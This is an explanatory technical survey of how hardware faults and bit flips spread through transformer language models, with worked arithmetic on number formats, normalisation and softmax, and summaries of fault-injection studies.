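# How Hardware Faults Spread Through Transformer Models and When They Cause Accuracy Collapse

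## Transformers, hardware faults and how faults are injected

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer stores billions of numbers, called weights, and answers a prompt by multiplying them with numbers that represent the text. The chips that do this arithmetic are very reliable, but with enough chips running for enough hours, faults occur. A particle can flip a bit in memory, or a worn circuit can return a wrong product, making one number in the computation incorrect. Later steps may erase that error or spread it until the model's output is useless.

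A single fault usually does little damage. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) corrupted one value per run in more than 13 million runs, and average performance fell by 2.28% relative to fault-free runs. But flipping one carefully chosen bit can ruin a model. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) did this to three reasoning models that had solved between 78% and 94% of 50 maths problems, and afterwards none of them solved any. In one single-flip run that they examined closely, the text was gibberish from the first words.

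Careful choice of bits explains part of the contrast. When Galil and colleagues flipped 100 random sign bits, which determine whether a weight is positive or negative, one of the three models still solved 92% of the problems, down from 94%. But random flips can also cause accuracy to collapse. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) injected random flips into the most sensitive bit position of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, at an average of only 0.15 flips per trial. Accuracy still fell to near-random levels in one trial in 100.

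### One block of a transformer

A model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks with the same layout. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model that *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) uses as a test case, has 32 blocks. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream, and each block adds to it rather than overwriting it.

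A block begins with normalisation, which rescales a token's vector by its own spread. In the common version, RMSNorm, each coordinate becomes

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $g_i$ is a learned factor. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.) The block works on this rescaled copy, while the residual stream keeps its original values.

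Three weight matrices turn the copy into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, which gives a score $s_{ij}$. Softmax converts token $i$'s scores into positive weights that sum to one, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}}/\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$, and the block averages the values with those weights. This step, called attention, is the only point in the block where one token's vector, or an error in it, can affect another's. The output projection, the last matrix product of the attention half, turns the averaged values into a vector of the original length, which the block adds to the residual stream.

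The feed-forward half handles each token separately. A second normalisation rescales the updated stream. Two matrices, the up projection and the gate projection, each expand the result into a longer vector; the gate vector goes through a smooth nonlinear function, and the block multiplies the two element by element. The down projection compresses the product back to the original length, and a second addition puts it into the residual stream. Written out, with $x$ the vector on entry and $x'$ on exit, the block computes

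$$h = x + W_{\text{out}}\,\text{attention}(\text{norm}(x))$$

$$x' = h + W_{\text{down}}\,\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,\text{norm}(h)) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,\text{norm}(h)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. After the last block, one more normalisation and one more matrix product give every word in the model's vocabulary a score, its logit, and the next token comes from the highest-scoring candidates.

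Seven of these steps (query, key, value, output, up, gate and down) multiply a vector by a weight matrix. They take nearly all the computation because a matrix product needs one multiplication for every entry of the matrix, while normalisation and addition need only a few operations per coordinate. In Phi-3.5-mini, the down projection maps 8,192 numbers to 3,072, which takes about 25 million multiplications per token, while the addition step that follows takes 3,072 additions. Sun and colleagues report that these linear layers account for 94% of all computation in Llama2-7B with 1,024 tokens of text. Much of the rest is the pairwise comparison inside attention, which is also a matrix product but has no stored weights.

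A random hardware fault will most likely hit a linear layer, because the hardware spends most of its time on those layers. Sun and colleagues therefore injected faults only into linear layers, so their average does not cover errors that first appear in a softmax or normalisation.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A model generates an answer in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one forward pass (one trip through the stack of blocks) and produces the first token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as the input to the next pass.

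Every decode step needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens for attention. To avoid recomputing them, the model stores them in a KV cache in GPU memory, which it creates during prefill and extends at every decode step.

An error can carry forward through generated tokens, which go back into the model as input, and through the cache, whose entries remain available to every later token. Huang and colleagues therefore separate the computation of the first answer token from prefill, although most descriptions combine them. They process all the prompt tokens to build the cache, then run the last prompt token again on its own to produce that token. This lets them place a fault in either the stored context or the computation of the first token and tell the two effects apart.

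### What goes wrong in the hardware

A fault is the hardware event, such as a flipped bit, and an error is the wrong number it leaves in a computation. Some faults are transient, meaning that the circuit malfunctions once and then works normally. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on continuing training runs through hardware failures, attributes transient faults to shrinking transistors, low operating voltage and high-energy particles from cosmic radiation.

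Other faults are permanent, caused by manufacturing defects or lasting physical damage. *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal of a chip's wiring. A permanent fault may appear only under certain workloads, temperatures or voltages (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026).

Permanent damage may be the larger problem in data centres. Meta (2025) puts silent miscomputation at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips of the kind cosmic rays cause, but gives no time span for either figure. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that silent faults at ByteDance often emerged only as chips aged, and devices that had passed general stress tests often failed on particular training data. Most injection experiments nevertheless simulate transient faults,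 which are simpler to model.

Attackers can also cause faults on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly activates the same rows of a memory chip until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change. The first such attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, *GPUHammer* (2025), cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Galil and colleagues list other methods, including compromising firmware and disturbing a chip's voltage.

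A fault's effect on the model depends less on its cause than on where the error occurs. A computation fault is a wrong result from an arithmetic unit, and it corrupts an activation (an intermediate value) in a single forward pass. A memory fault changes a stored value, usually a weight, and every computation that uses the weight is wrong until the weight is restored. A momentary particle strike can therefore cause an error that lasts for days.

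Error-correcting memory (ECC) guards against some of these faults by storing check bits beside the data. GPU makers often prefer a scheme that corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. Ko and colleagues describe the usual budget as 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. The code also detects about 99.6% of errors with more than two flips. When it detects an error it cannot correct, the job normally has to stop. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the run 72 times, about once every 18 hours. The memory chips in those GPUs also had their own layer of correction, but it misses faults in the wiring between the stacked memory dies and some failures that corrupt 32 bits at once.

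The larger gap is that ECC only verifies that memory returns what the chip stored, so a wrong product from an arithmetic unit enters memory with valid check bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026) sorts the outcomes of a fault into four: it has no effect on the output, the hardware corrects it, the hardware detects it but can't repair it, or the output is wrong and the hardware reports nothing. The last outcome is silent data corruption, and unprotected logic is a main source of it. Memory with ECC is not entirely safe from attack either. ECC was enough to stop the earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, but *GPUThor* (2026) targets GPUs with ECC switched on.

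### How an injection experiment works

Real hardware faults are too rare and too hard to repeat for researchers to wait for them, so researchers create the errors in software. Huang and colleagues built a tool for this called LLMFI, which uses a typical procedure.

The researcher first runs the model on a prompt without any fault, called the "golden" run, and records the answer. The researcher then chooses which bit to flip, specifying the block, the matrix or activation inside it, and the element, and when to flip it during prefill or decode. The tool runs the same prompt again and flips the bit at the chosen point. To imitate a computation fault, it changes an activation straight after the operation that produced it. To imitate a memory fault, it changes a weight just before the operation that reads it. The researcher compares the two answers. Sun and colleagues also flip the weight back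 so that the next run starts from a fault-free model.

The comparison only works if the fault-free model gives the same answer every time. Chatbots normally pick each token with some randomness, so both groups instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score.

The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit is flipped. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its scale, and mantissa bits that hold its digits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, while flipping a mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its size. A model will therefore look very robust if the injector never flips exponent bits. Howard (2025), in *GoldenTransformer*, flipped only mantissa bits in GPT-2, a small early language model, and saw a statistically significant effect in just one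 of the ten layers tested. That experiment used 100 short pieces of text, so it is weak evidence about transformers, but it shows how much the injector's design can determine the result in advance.

Sun and colleagues estimate that testing every bit would take billions or even trillions of experiments, so they sample fault locations at random, with 1,000 runs per question for multiple-choice and maths tasks. They inject one fault per run because they consider two faults within the seconds an answer takes extremely unlikely. Ko and colleagues instead set a bit error rate, the probability that any given bit is flipped, and let chance determine the number of flips in each trial. This suits the study of failing memory, but researchers cannot tell from a collapse at a given rate which bit caused it.

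Because of ECC, researchers disagree about how many bits to flip. Sun and colleagues assume that ECC repairs single flips in memory, so each of their memory faults flips two bits of one weight. Huang and colleagues flip one bit, arguing that some GPUs and some on-chip storage lack full protection and that a single flip is the smallest disturbance worth studying. The usual ECC would repair the single flip and detect the double one, so both experiments describe memory whose protection is absent, switched off or bypassed. Flipping bits in software also only approximates faults in circuits. In the gate-level simulations of Tung and colleagues, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of bit-flip events.

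### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Its floor is the score from random guessing, which is 25% on four-way multiple choice and about zero on open-ended maths problems.

Researchers report a loss of accuracy in two ways, both usually written with a percent sign. If $A_0$ is the fault-free accuracy and $A_f$ the accuracy with faults, the drop in percentage points is $A_0 - A_f$ and the relative drop is $(A_0 - A_f)/A_0$. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the three models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 42.43% without faults and 37.43% with a memory fault during the first-token step, a drop of 5 percentage points or a relative drop of 11.8%. Huang and colleagues report the drop in percentage points. Sun and colleagues divide the faulty score by the fault-free one, so their 2.28% is a relative drop, and a model at 80% would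 fall to about 78.2%. Galil and colleagues also use the relative drop.

For single answers, Sun and colleagues call a run masked if the final answer matches the correct reference answer, and count it as silent data corruption if it does not. A run that would have been wrong without the fault therefore counts as corrupted even if the fault changed nothing. Dividing the score under faults by the fault-free score accounts for this. A fault can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Sun and colleagues saw scores rise under computation faults on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

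Perplexity needs no questions at all. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If the model gives the actual tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ the probabilities $p(t_1), \dots, p(t_N)$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's next-token predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

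Collapse means that a model performs near chance or produces output that no longer makes sense, rather than losing a few percent of its accuracy. An average score can hide it. If a model scores 80% and a fault reduces 2 runs in 100 to zero without affecting the other 98, the average falls to 78.4%. The same 2% relative drop would appear if every run got slightly worse.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) show how skewed the results behind an average can be. They flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in 500 trials. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 it passed 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442. Each trial contained many flips, so Liu and Chen took representative failures, narrowed down the set of flips and replayed the suspects one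 at a time. Some of these flips reproduced the collapse alone, and Liu and Chen call such a bit a single point of failure.

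## What the arithmetic predicts about error growth

Even without experiments, arithmetic explains much of why some bit flips are harmless and others cause failure on their own. The number format determines the size of the first wrong value, and the transformer's architecture determines how many other values it reaches.

### The size of the first error

With exponent $E$ and mantissa fraction $m$ (between 0 and 1), the bits of a floating-point number stand for

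$$\pm\,2^{E-b}\,(1+m)$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset. FP16, the standard 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and $b = 15$. Bfloat16 (BF16) has eight exponent bits and $b = 127$, so it covers a far wider range with fewer digits.

FP16 stores 0.5, or $2^{-1}$, with $E = 14$, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and changes the number to $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. BF16 stores 0.5 with $E = 126$, and the same flip gives 254, which changes the number to $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. In general, flipping this bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 65,536 in FP16 and by about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in BF16, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor.

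The top exponent bit is 0 for numbers smaller than 2 in magnitude and 1 for numbers of 2 or more. A flip therefore inflates small numbers and shrinks large ones:

| Correct value | FP16 after the flip | BF16 after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | about 655 | about $3.4 \times 10^{36}$ |
| 0.5 | 32,768 | about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |
| 1 | infinity | infinity |
| 1.5 | NaN | NaN |
| 4 | about 0.00006 | about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ |

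Flipping the top exponent bit of a number from 1 up to 2 produces an exponent of all ones. Both formats reserve that exponent for infinity if the mantissa is zero, and for NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result) if it is not.

Only a flip in the top exponent bit can turn a small number into an enormous one. If a number's magnitude is below 2, its top exponent bit is 0, and flipping any other bit leaves the magnitude below 2. Nearly all weights are far smaller than 2, so almost every enormous error in a 16-bit weight comes from that one bit, which also accounted for most corrupted outputs in the campaign of Sun and colleagues. Many activations exceed 2, and flipping their lower exponent bits can also cause enormous errors. For example, flipping the second-highest exponent bit of a 4 in BF16 gives about $7 \times 10^{19}$.

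Integer formats have no exponent. An INT8 model stores each weight as a whole number of steps between −128 and 127, and each group of weights shares a step size. Flipping the top bit moves the weight by 128 steps, so 10 becomes −118. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5, a step is about 0.004 and the flip changes the weight by about 0.5. The worst single flip therefore adds or subtracts roughly the largest weight in the group. That may be 50 times the size of a typical weight, which is far less than a factor of 65,536.

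### How many numbers become wrong

The activations form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. A matrix product computes each output coordinate as $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$, separately for each row.

If one activation $x_j$ is wrong by $\delta x_j$ for one token, the next matrix product gives

$$\delta y_i = W_{ij}\,\delta x_j \quad\text{for every } i,$$

so every coordinate in that token's row is wrong and the other rows are untouched. If instead one weight $W_{ij}$ is wrong by $\delta W_{ij}$, then

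$$\delta y_i = x_j\,\delta W_{ij} \quad\text{for every token},$$

so one column is wrong all the way down the table. The error differs from row to row because each token has its own $x_j$, and a token with $x_j = 0$ escapes entirely. Sun and colleagues saw both patterns when they traced individual faults.

The number of wrong values grows quickly from one block to the next. Phi-3.5-mini's down projection has 3,072 outputs per token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one wrong input activation to this projection at token 600 makes all 3,072 of that token's outputs wrong. In the next block, tokens 600 to 1,000 use token 600's key and value in attention, which puts errors in 401 rows, or about 1.2 million numbers. Tokens before 600 stay correct. One wrong weight in the same projection corrupts only 1,000 numbers at first, one for each token, but the next block's matrix products spread the errors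 to all 3 million entries of the 1,000 × 3,072 activation table.

Most of those 3 million errors may be too small to affect anything. But the formula $\delta y_i = x_j\,\delta W_{ij}$ shows that a bit flip that changes a weight only modestly can still do serious harm when $x_j$ is large. This probably explains the single points of failure that Liu and Chen found in 8-bit weights, where $\delta W$ is never huge. The large $x_j$ would come from an outlier channel (a coordinate that is very large in normal operation).

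### Small errors in the residual stream

Let $x_l$ be the residual stream entering block $l$, and let $f_l(x_l)$ be everything that the block adds to it, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$. If a fault has shifted the stream by $\delta_l$, the shift after the block is

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + f_l(x_l+\delta_l) - f_l(x_l) \approx (I + J_l)\,\delta_l.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_l$ is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output of the block changes with each input. The approximation treats $f_l$ as linear over the distance $\delta_l$, so it holds only for small errors.

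Repeating the step from the faulty block to the end of a model with $L$ blocks multiplies the matrices together. Write $\rho_l$ for the largest factor by which $J_l$ can stretch any vector. One block then makes the error at most $1 + \rho_l$ times as long, and an error that enters the stream before block $l$ satisfies

$$\|\delta_{L+1}\| \;\le\; \prod_{k=l}^{L}(1+\rho_k)\;\|\delta_l\|$$

where the double bars mean length. Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derived a bound of this form for rounding errors, which appear in every layer at once:

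$$\frac{\|\tilde{x}_L - x_L\|}{\|x_L\|} \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{M_l}{\|x_L\|} \prod_{k=l+1}^{L}(1+\rho_k)$$

In this version $x_L$ is the final output, $\tilde{x}_L$ is the same output in low precision, $\epsilon$ is the relative rounding error of the format, and $M_l$ measures how much error layer $l$ creates by itself. For a single fault, only the term for the faulty layer remains.

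The product grows exponentially with depth. If every $\rho_k$ is 0.1, the bound on error growth over 32 blocks is a factor of 21. At 0.5 it is about 430,000, and at 1 it is over 4 billion. If errors grew that fast in practice, rounding errors alone would make every language model unusable.

The bound is loose because it assumes that every block stretches the error as much as it can. That would require the error to leave each block pointing in exactly the direction that the next block stretches most. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly always close to perpendicular. If each block adds a piece that is perpendicular to the existing error and a tenth as long, the error's length grows by $\sqrt{1+0.1^2}$ per block, or a factor of only 1.17 over 32 blocks, compared with 21 under the bound. If each piece is half as long as the existing error, the factor is about 36 instead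 of 430,000.

How much an error grows depends strongly on its direction. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) examines the map from the input embedding of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 32 blocks, to its final hidden state. For the prompt "The capital of France is", that map multiplies an error in the most sensitive direction by about 615 and one in the least sensitive direction by about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, effectively erasing it. Growth by a factor of 615 over 32 blocks averages only about 22% per block.

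Residual connections both preserve and dilute an error. The identity matrix in $I + J_l$ carries the error through each block at full size, and the error shrinks only if a block writes something that cancels it. Meanwhile, each block adds its own correct update to the stream. If these updates increase the stream's norm tenfold while the error's norm stays the same, the relative error falls to a tenth. Later blocks work on normalised copies of the stream, so the relative error is what affects them.

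There is indirect evidence for dilution in fault-free models. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly each input token contributes to each output vector before and after every component of the feed-forward block, in 11 BERT-style models and two small generative models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. The feed-forward network changed these contributions, and the residual and normalisation layers around it tended to weaken the change. The study measured normal outputs, not errors, but an error that the down projection writes into the stream goes through the same residual addition.

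Rounding can also erase an error. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If a coordinate holds 100 and a block's update to it is wrong by 0.1, the sum usually rounds to the same number as it would without the error. About one time in five it rounds to a neighbouring number instead, and the error becomes 0.5.

Islam and colleagues observed this all-or-nothing behaviour at a much smaller scale. They moved the input embedding in tiny steps, in 32-bit precision, and recorded how the final hidden state responded. On 100 prompts from each of two test sets, the median response was exactly zero, while the mean slope was in the millions. The mean slope is large because it comes from dividing a small jump by a far smaller step. For example, a jump of $10^{-4}$ across a step of $10^{-10}$ gives a slope of a million. The largest total movement on either test set was about 0.015.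 When the group instead used a perturbation of size 0.1, growth through the layers broadly followed the stretching factors of the Jacobian, as the linear recursion predicts.

A bit flip normally introduces a much larger error than 32-bit rounding does. Flipping even the lowest mantissa bit in BF16 changes a number by at least 0.4%, which is tens of thousands of times more. But a small error of either kind can still change a token when the two highest logits are almost equal. Islam and colleagues built such inputs, then shifted the embedding across a grid of points, by up to $10^{-8}$ in each of two directions. The winning token differed between neighbouring grid points about 16% of the time.

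Baek tested the product formula on GPT-2 by comparing 16-bit runs with a 32-bit reference. The practical version replaces exact Jacobian norms with quantities that take little compute to measure during a run. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual error across 18 runs, compared with 0.21 for a version without the $(1+\rho_k)$ factors. Including the factors improved the predictions in 17 of the 18 runs, so the later blocks do affect how far an error spreads. But a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation, so the formula is a rough guide to which inputs and layers are risky and predicts individual outcomes poorly.

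### Attention and normalisation factors

The quantities $M_l$ and $\rho_l$ bundle together everything inside a block. Baek separates the attention part. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be the matrices of queries, keys and values, and let $S = QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_q}$ be the scores, which models scale by the square root of the query length $d_q$. If $P$ is the matrix of attention weights after softmax, the relative rounding error of the output $PV$ is at most about

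$$\epsilon\,\big(\kappa_{\text{softmax}} + c\,\chi_{\text{score}} + c'\big)\,\kappa_{\text{val}}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ depend on the hardware and software, and

$$\kappa_{\text{softmax}} = \frac{\|S\|}{\|P\|}D,\qquad \chi_{\text{score}} = \frac{\|Q\|\,\|K\|}{\|P\|\sqrt{d_q}}D,\qquad \kappa_{\text{val}} = \frac{\|P\|\,\|V\|}{\|PV\|}.$$

$D$ is the maximum sensitivity of softmax over all tokens in the prompt. $\kappa_{\text{softmax}}$ is large when the scores are large, because a given relative error in a large score is a large absolute error. Queries and keys with large norms make $\chi_{\text{score}}$ large even when their dot products are small, because the rounding errors of large terms remain after the terms cancel. Similar cancellation among the values makes $\kappa_{\text{val}}$ large.

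$D$ can never exceed one half. Much earlier work had assumed a limit of 1, but *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved the lower limit for every standard way of measuring vector length and checked it on models including GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B. So if no score is wrong by more than 0.1, no attention weight is wrong by more than 0.05.

When softmax gives two tokens weights $a$ and $1-a$, its sensitivity to errors in the scores is $2a(1-a)$. That is one half when the tokens tie, and only about 0.02 when one has 99% of the weight. Small score errors therefore barely change the attention weights when one token has nearly all the weight.

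For normalisation, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derived the Jacobian exactly. For RMSNorm, and leaving out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$J_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|x\|}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ multiplies each coordinate by its learned factor. The fraction in front shrinks as the stream grows, which is the dilution effect in symbols: the same absolute error matters less in a longer vector. The bracket removes whatever part of the error points along $x$ itself, because stretching the whole vector changes nothing after rescaling. If the learned factors are all equal, a small relative error in the vector's length or direction never grows in RMSNorm.

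LayerNorm lacks that guarantee because it subtracts the mean first. If a vector's coordinates are around 10 and vary by about 1, the subtraction removes most of the vector but leaves the error, so the relative error can grow about tenfold. Budzinskiy and colleagues still conclude that neither kind of normalisation is always less sensitive, because sensitivity depends on the vector and on how one measures the error. Baek's LayerNorm factor also rises as the spread of the vector falls. Raising the small constant under the square root lowers the factor, and Baek uses this to repair layers at risk.

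Budzinskiy and colleagues also derived a worst-case bound for the whole stack, in which stability depends on both the size of the weights and the growth of the residual stream. Making the output and down projections smaller does not necessarily reduce the relative error. If the stream shrinks in proportion, the relative error stays the same, as the group confirmed with GPT-2. Their bounds on the sensitivity of attention do not grow with prompt length.

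These analyses model rounding, which limits what they can predict about faults. Both keep only the leading terms for small errors. Baek treats the hardware constants as fixed instead of deriving them, tests only GPT-2, and leaves RMSNorm for later work. Budzinskiy and colleagues leave out the KV cache and overflow, and assume the worst case for every rounding. BF16 rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4%, and a mantissa flip by at most half, so the theories plausibly extend to mantissa flips. They don't apply to faults that multiply a number by 65,536.

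### Large errors and RMSNorm

Take a residual vector with $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates, all of size about 1, and suppose a fault sets one of them to $e$. The root mean square was 1. It is now

$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}095 + e^2}{4{,}096}} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{e^2}{d}}$$

and RMSNorm divides every coordinate by it, the correct ones included. With the learned factors set to 1, the results are:

| Corrupted value $e$ | Other coordinates shrink by | Corrupted value after RMSNorm | Its share of the squared length |
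|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 54 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 63.9 | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 156 | 64.0 | over 99.99% |
| 32,768 | 512 | 64.0 | over 99.99% |

An error of 10 is ten times the size of a normal coordinate but has almost no effect. Errors start to matter when $e^2$ is comparable to $d$, so the threshold is near $\sqrt{d} = 64$. Well below 64, the divisor is about $1 + e^2/2d$ and hardly changes. Well above it, the divisor is about $e/\sqrt{d}$, so a tenfold increase in the error makes every correct coordinate ten times smaller.

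The linear approximation fails for an error of 10,000 in a coordinate that should be 1. The Jacobian predicts that the corrupted coordinate will still be about 10,000 after normalisation, but its true value is 64. The Jacobian also predicts that the other coordinates will fall by 244%, which would reverse their signs.

RMSNorm reduces the faulty value from 32,768 to 64 in the third column, but it does not contain the fault. The normalised vector always has the same total length, and nearly all of that length now lies in one coordinate, so the next matrix product returns about 64 times one column of its weight matrix. If weights have typical size $s$ and coordinates have random signs, a healthy output is also about $64s$, because 4,096 terms of random sign add up to about 64 times one term. The block's output is therefore of normal size, but it hardly depends on the token.

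The threshold for real activations depends on their scale. For an error vector $\delta$ roughly perpendicular to the stream $x$, the other coordinates shrink by

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|x\|^2}}$$

so the damage starts when the error is about as long as the whole vector. How many coordinates share the error makes no difference. A fault in the up projection that the down projection spreads over every coordinate does the same harm to the normalisation as a single spike of equal length. A stream that contains outlier channels is already long, which raises the threshold.

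With the threshold at 64, FP16 and BF16 behave very differently. An FP16 activation of 0.001 becomes about 65 when its top exponent bit flips, so smaller activations stay under the threshold even after the worst possible flip. In BF16, the same flip takes any number between about $2 \times 10^{-37}$ and 2 past 64, which covers practically every nonzero number below 2 in a model. Numbers from 2 upwards become vanishingly small.

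The effect of a weight fault also depends on the incoming activation. Suppose a fault changes an FP16 down-projection weight from 0.01 to 655. Tokens with an incoming activation of 0.2 receive an error of 131 in one coordinate, and their other coordinates shrink by a factor of about 2.3. Tokens with an incoming activation near zero are barely affected.

BF16 errors can be so large that the normalisation overflows. Software usually squares the coordinates in 32-bit precision, where any number above about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ has a square too large to represent. The mean square becomes infinite, and dividing finite numbers by infinity turns the whole vector into zeros. If the stream already holds an infinity, dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. One NaN makes its token's whole vector NaN at the next normalisation, and attention then spreads the NaNs to every later token. Ordinary arithmetic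 does not remove a NaN, though software can detect one with a simple check.

### Why a large error persists

RMSNorm rescales only a copy, so the residual stream still holds the value 10,000. The next block normalises the same vector and again receives an input whose uncorrupted coordinates are 156 times too small, as does every later block.

Ordinary updates cannot repair the corrupted coordinate. Near 10,000, FP16 numbers are 8 apart and BF16 numbers are 64 apart, so an update of size 1 is lost to rounding. The shrinkage eases only if the rest of the stream grows. Tenfold growth in later blocks would reduce it from a factor of 156 to about 16, which is still far too much. A fault in an early block has more blocks after it to dilute the error, but it also disturbs more of them.

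If one coordinate still dominates at the last normalisation, just before the logits are computed, the logits are close to a fixed multiple of one column of the final matrix, and the same words score highest whatever the prompt was. The output should therefore repeat a word or two, or be otherwise unrelated to the question. A corrupted weight can do this to every token, while a corrupted activation does it to one token, and later tokens may recover if they attend little to it.

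### Large errors in softmax

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so the weighted average of the value vectors can't be longer than the longest of them, however wrong the attention scores are. But a wrong score can change which vector dominates the average.

Suppose 1,000 tokens have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.1%. Adding 7 to one score raises that token's weight to about 52%, and adding 14 raises it to 99.9%. The token reaches half the total weight when the error is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of competing tokens, here about 6.9, which is far lower than the 64 that RMSNorm tolerated. Once the weight is close to 100%, a larger error changes little, so an error of 20 does about as much damage as one of 20,000.

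Flips in queries and keys easily produce these values, because the standard block applies no normalisation between the projections and softmax. Suppose a key coordinate of 0.5 becomes 32,768 in FP16, and queries have 64 coordinates. If a later token's query holds 0.1 in that position, its score for the corrupted token rises by about 410, and the corrupted token gets all its attention. If the query holds −0.1, the score falls by the same amount and the corrupted token gets none. A corrupted query affects only its own token, whose attention moves to whichever key is most extreme in that coordinate.

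To avoid overflow in the exponentials, software subtracts the largest score from all the scores before applying softmax. Budzinskiy and colleagues found that this step at most quadruples the sensitivity to small errors. If the largest score is infinity, subtracting it from itself gives NaN, and every weight for that token becomes NaN.

Value errors, by contrast, pass through attention in proportion to the attention weight, with no upper limit. An error of 32,768 in a value with a weight of 0.1 reaches the output projection as about 3,300 and can then push the residual stream past the RMSNorm threshold. If the weight is 0.0001, the error arrives as 3.3 and almost certainly has no effect.

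Training experiments give some support to this contrast. *TrainSDC* (2026) injected bit flips into query, key, value and feed-forward computations while training SmolLM2, a small open model. Errors on the query and key path consistently left larger final deviations than those of fault-free training. Errors in values and feed-forward outputs mainly caused large spikes that faded as training continued. The pattern held when the injections were ten times rarer, hit a different layer, or covered a fixed 1% of each tensor. It fits the idea that softmax turns a score error into a wrong choice of context without leaving an oversized number. But the main setup corrupted 100,000 elements at a time, and later training steps can repair damage that inference cannot, so this is only loose evidence about single faults in a finished model.

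## Single faults traced from layer to layer

Researchers can check these predictions by running a model twice on the same prompt, with a single fault in one of the runs, and comparing the activations after each step. Most injection experiments record only the final answer, so evidence about the intermediate steps comes from a few traces, which differ in the faults injected and the quantities measured.

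### One bit flipped in a weight and in an output

Sun and colleagues traced two faults, in separate runs, through the feed-forward half of block 10. Each fault flipped the top exponent bit of the value at position (20, 20) in the up projection, one in the weight matrix and the other in the output matrix. They plotted the resulting matrices as heat maps on a log scale, with extremely large values in yellow.

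The weight fault corrupted a whole column of the up projection's output, and the down projection then spread the error to every entry of its own output.

The activation fault began as one wrong number for one token. The down projection spread it along that token's row and left the other rows correct. The error could not reach other tokens before the next block's attention, and the normalisation in front of that attention masked it. Sun and colleagues use the two examples to explain why weight faults reduced accuracy more than computation faults did in their large campaign.

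The corrupted row and column follow from how matrix products work, so they should appear for almost any fault in an up projection. The masking is less certain to generalise. Normalisation rescales each token's row separately, so it would treat each of the weight fault's many bad rows as it treated the activation fault's single bad row. Sun and colleagues follow the weight fault only as far as the down projection, one step before that normalisation, so the two cases can't show that normalisation stops one fault and lets the other through. A simpler explanation of the difference is that the activation fault damages one token and the weight fault damages all of them.

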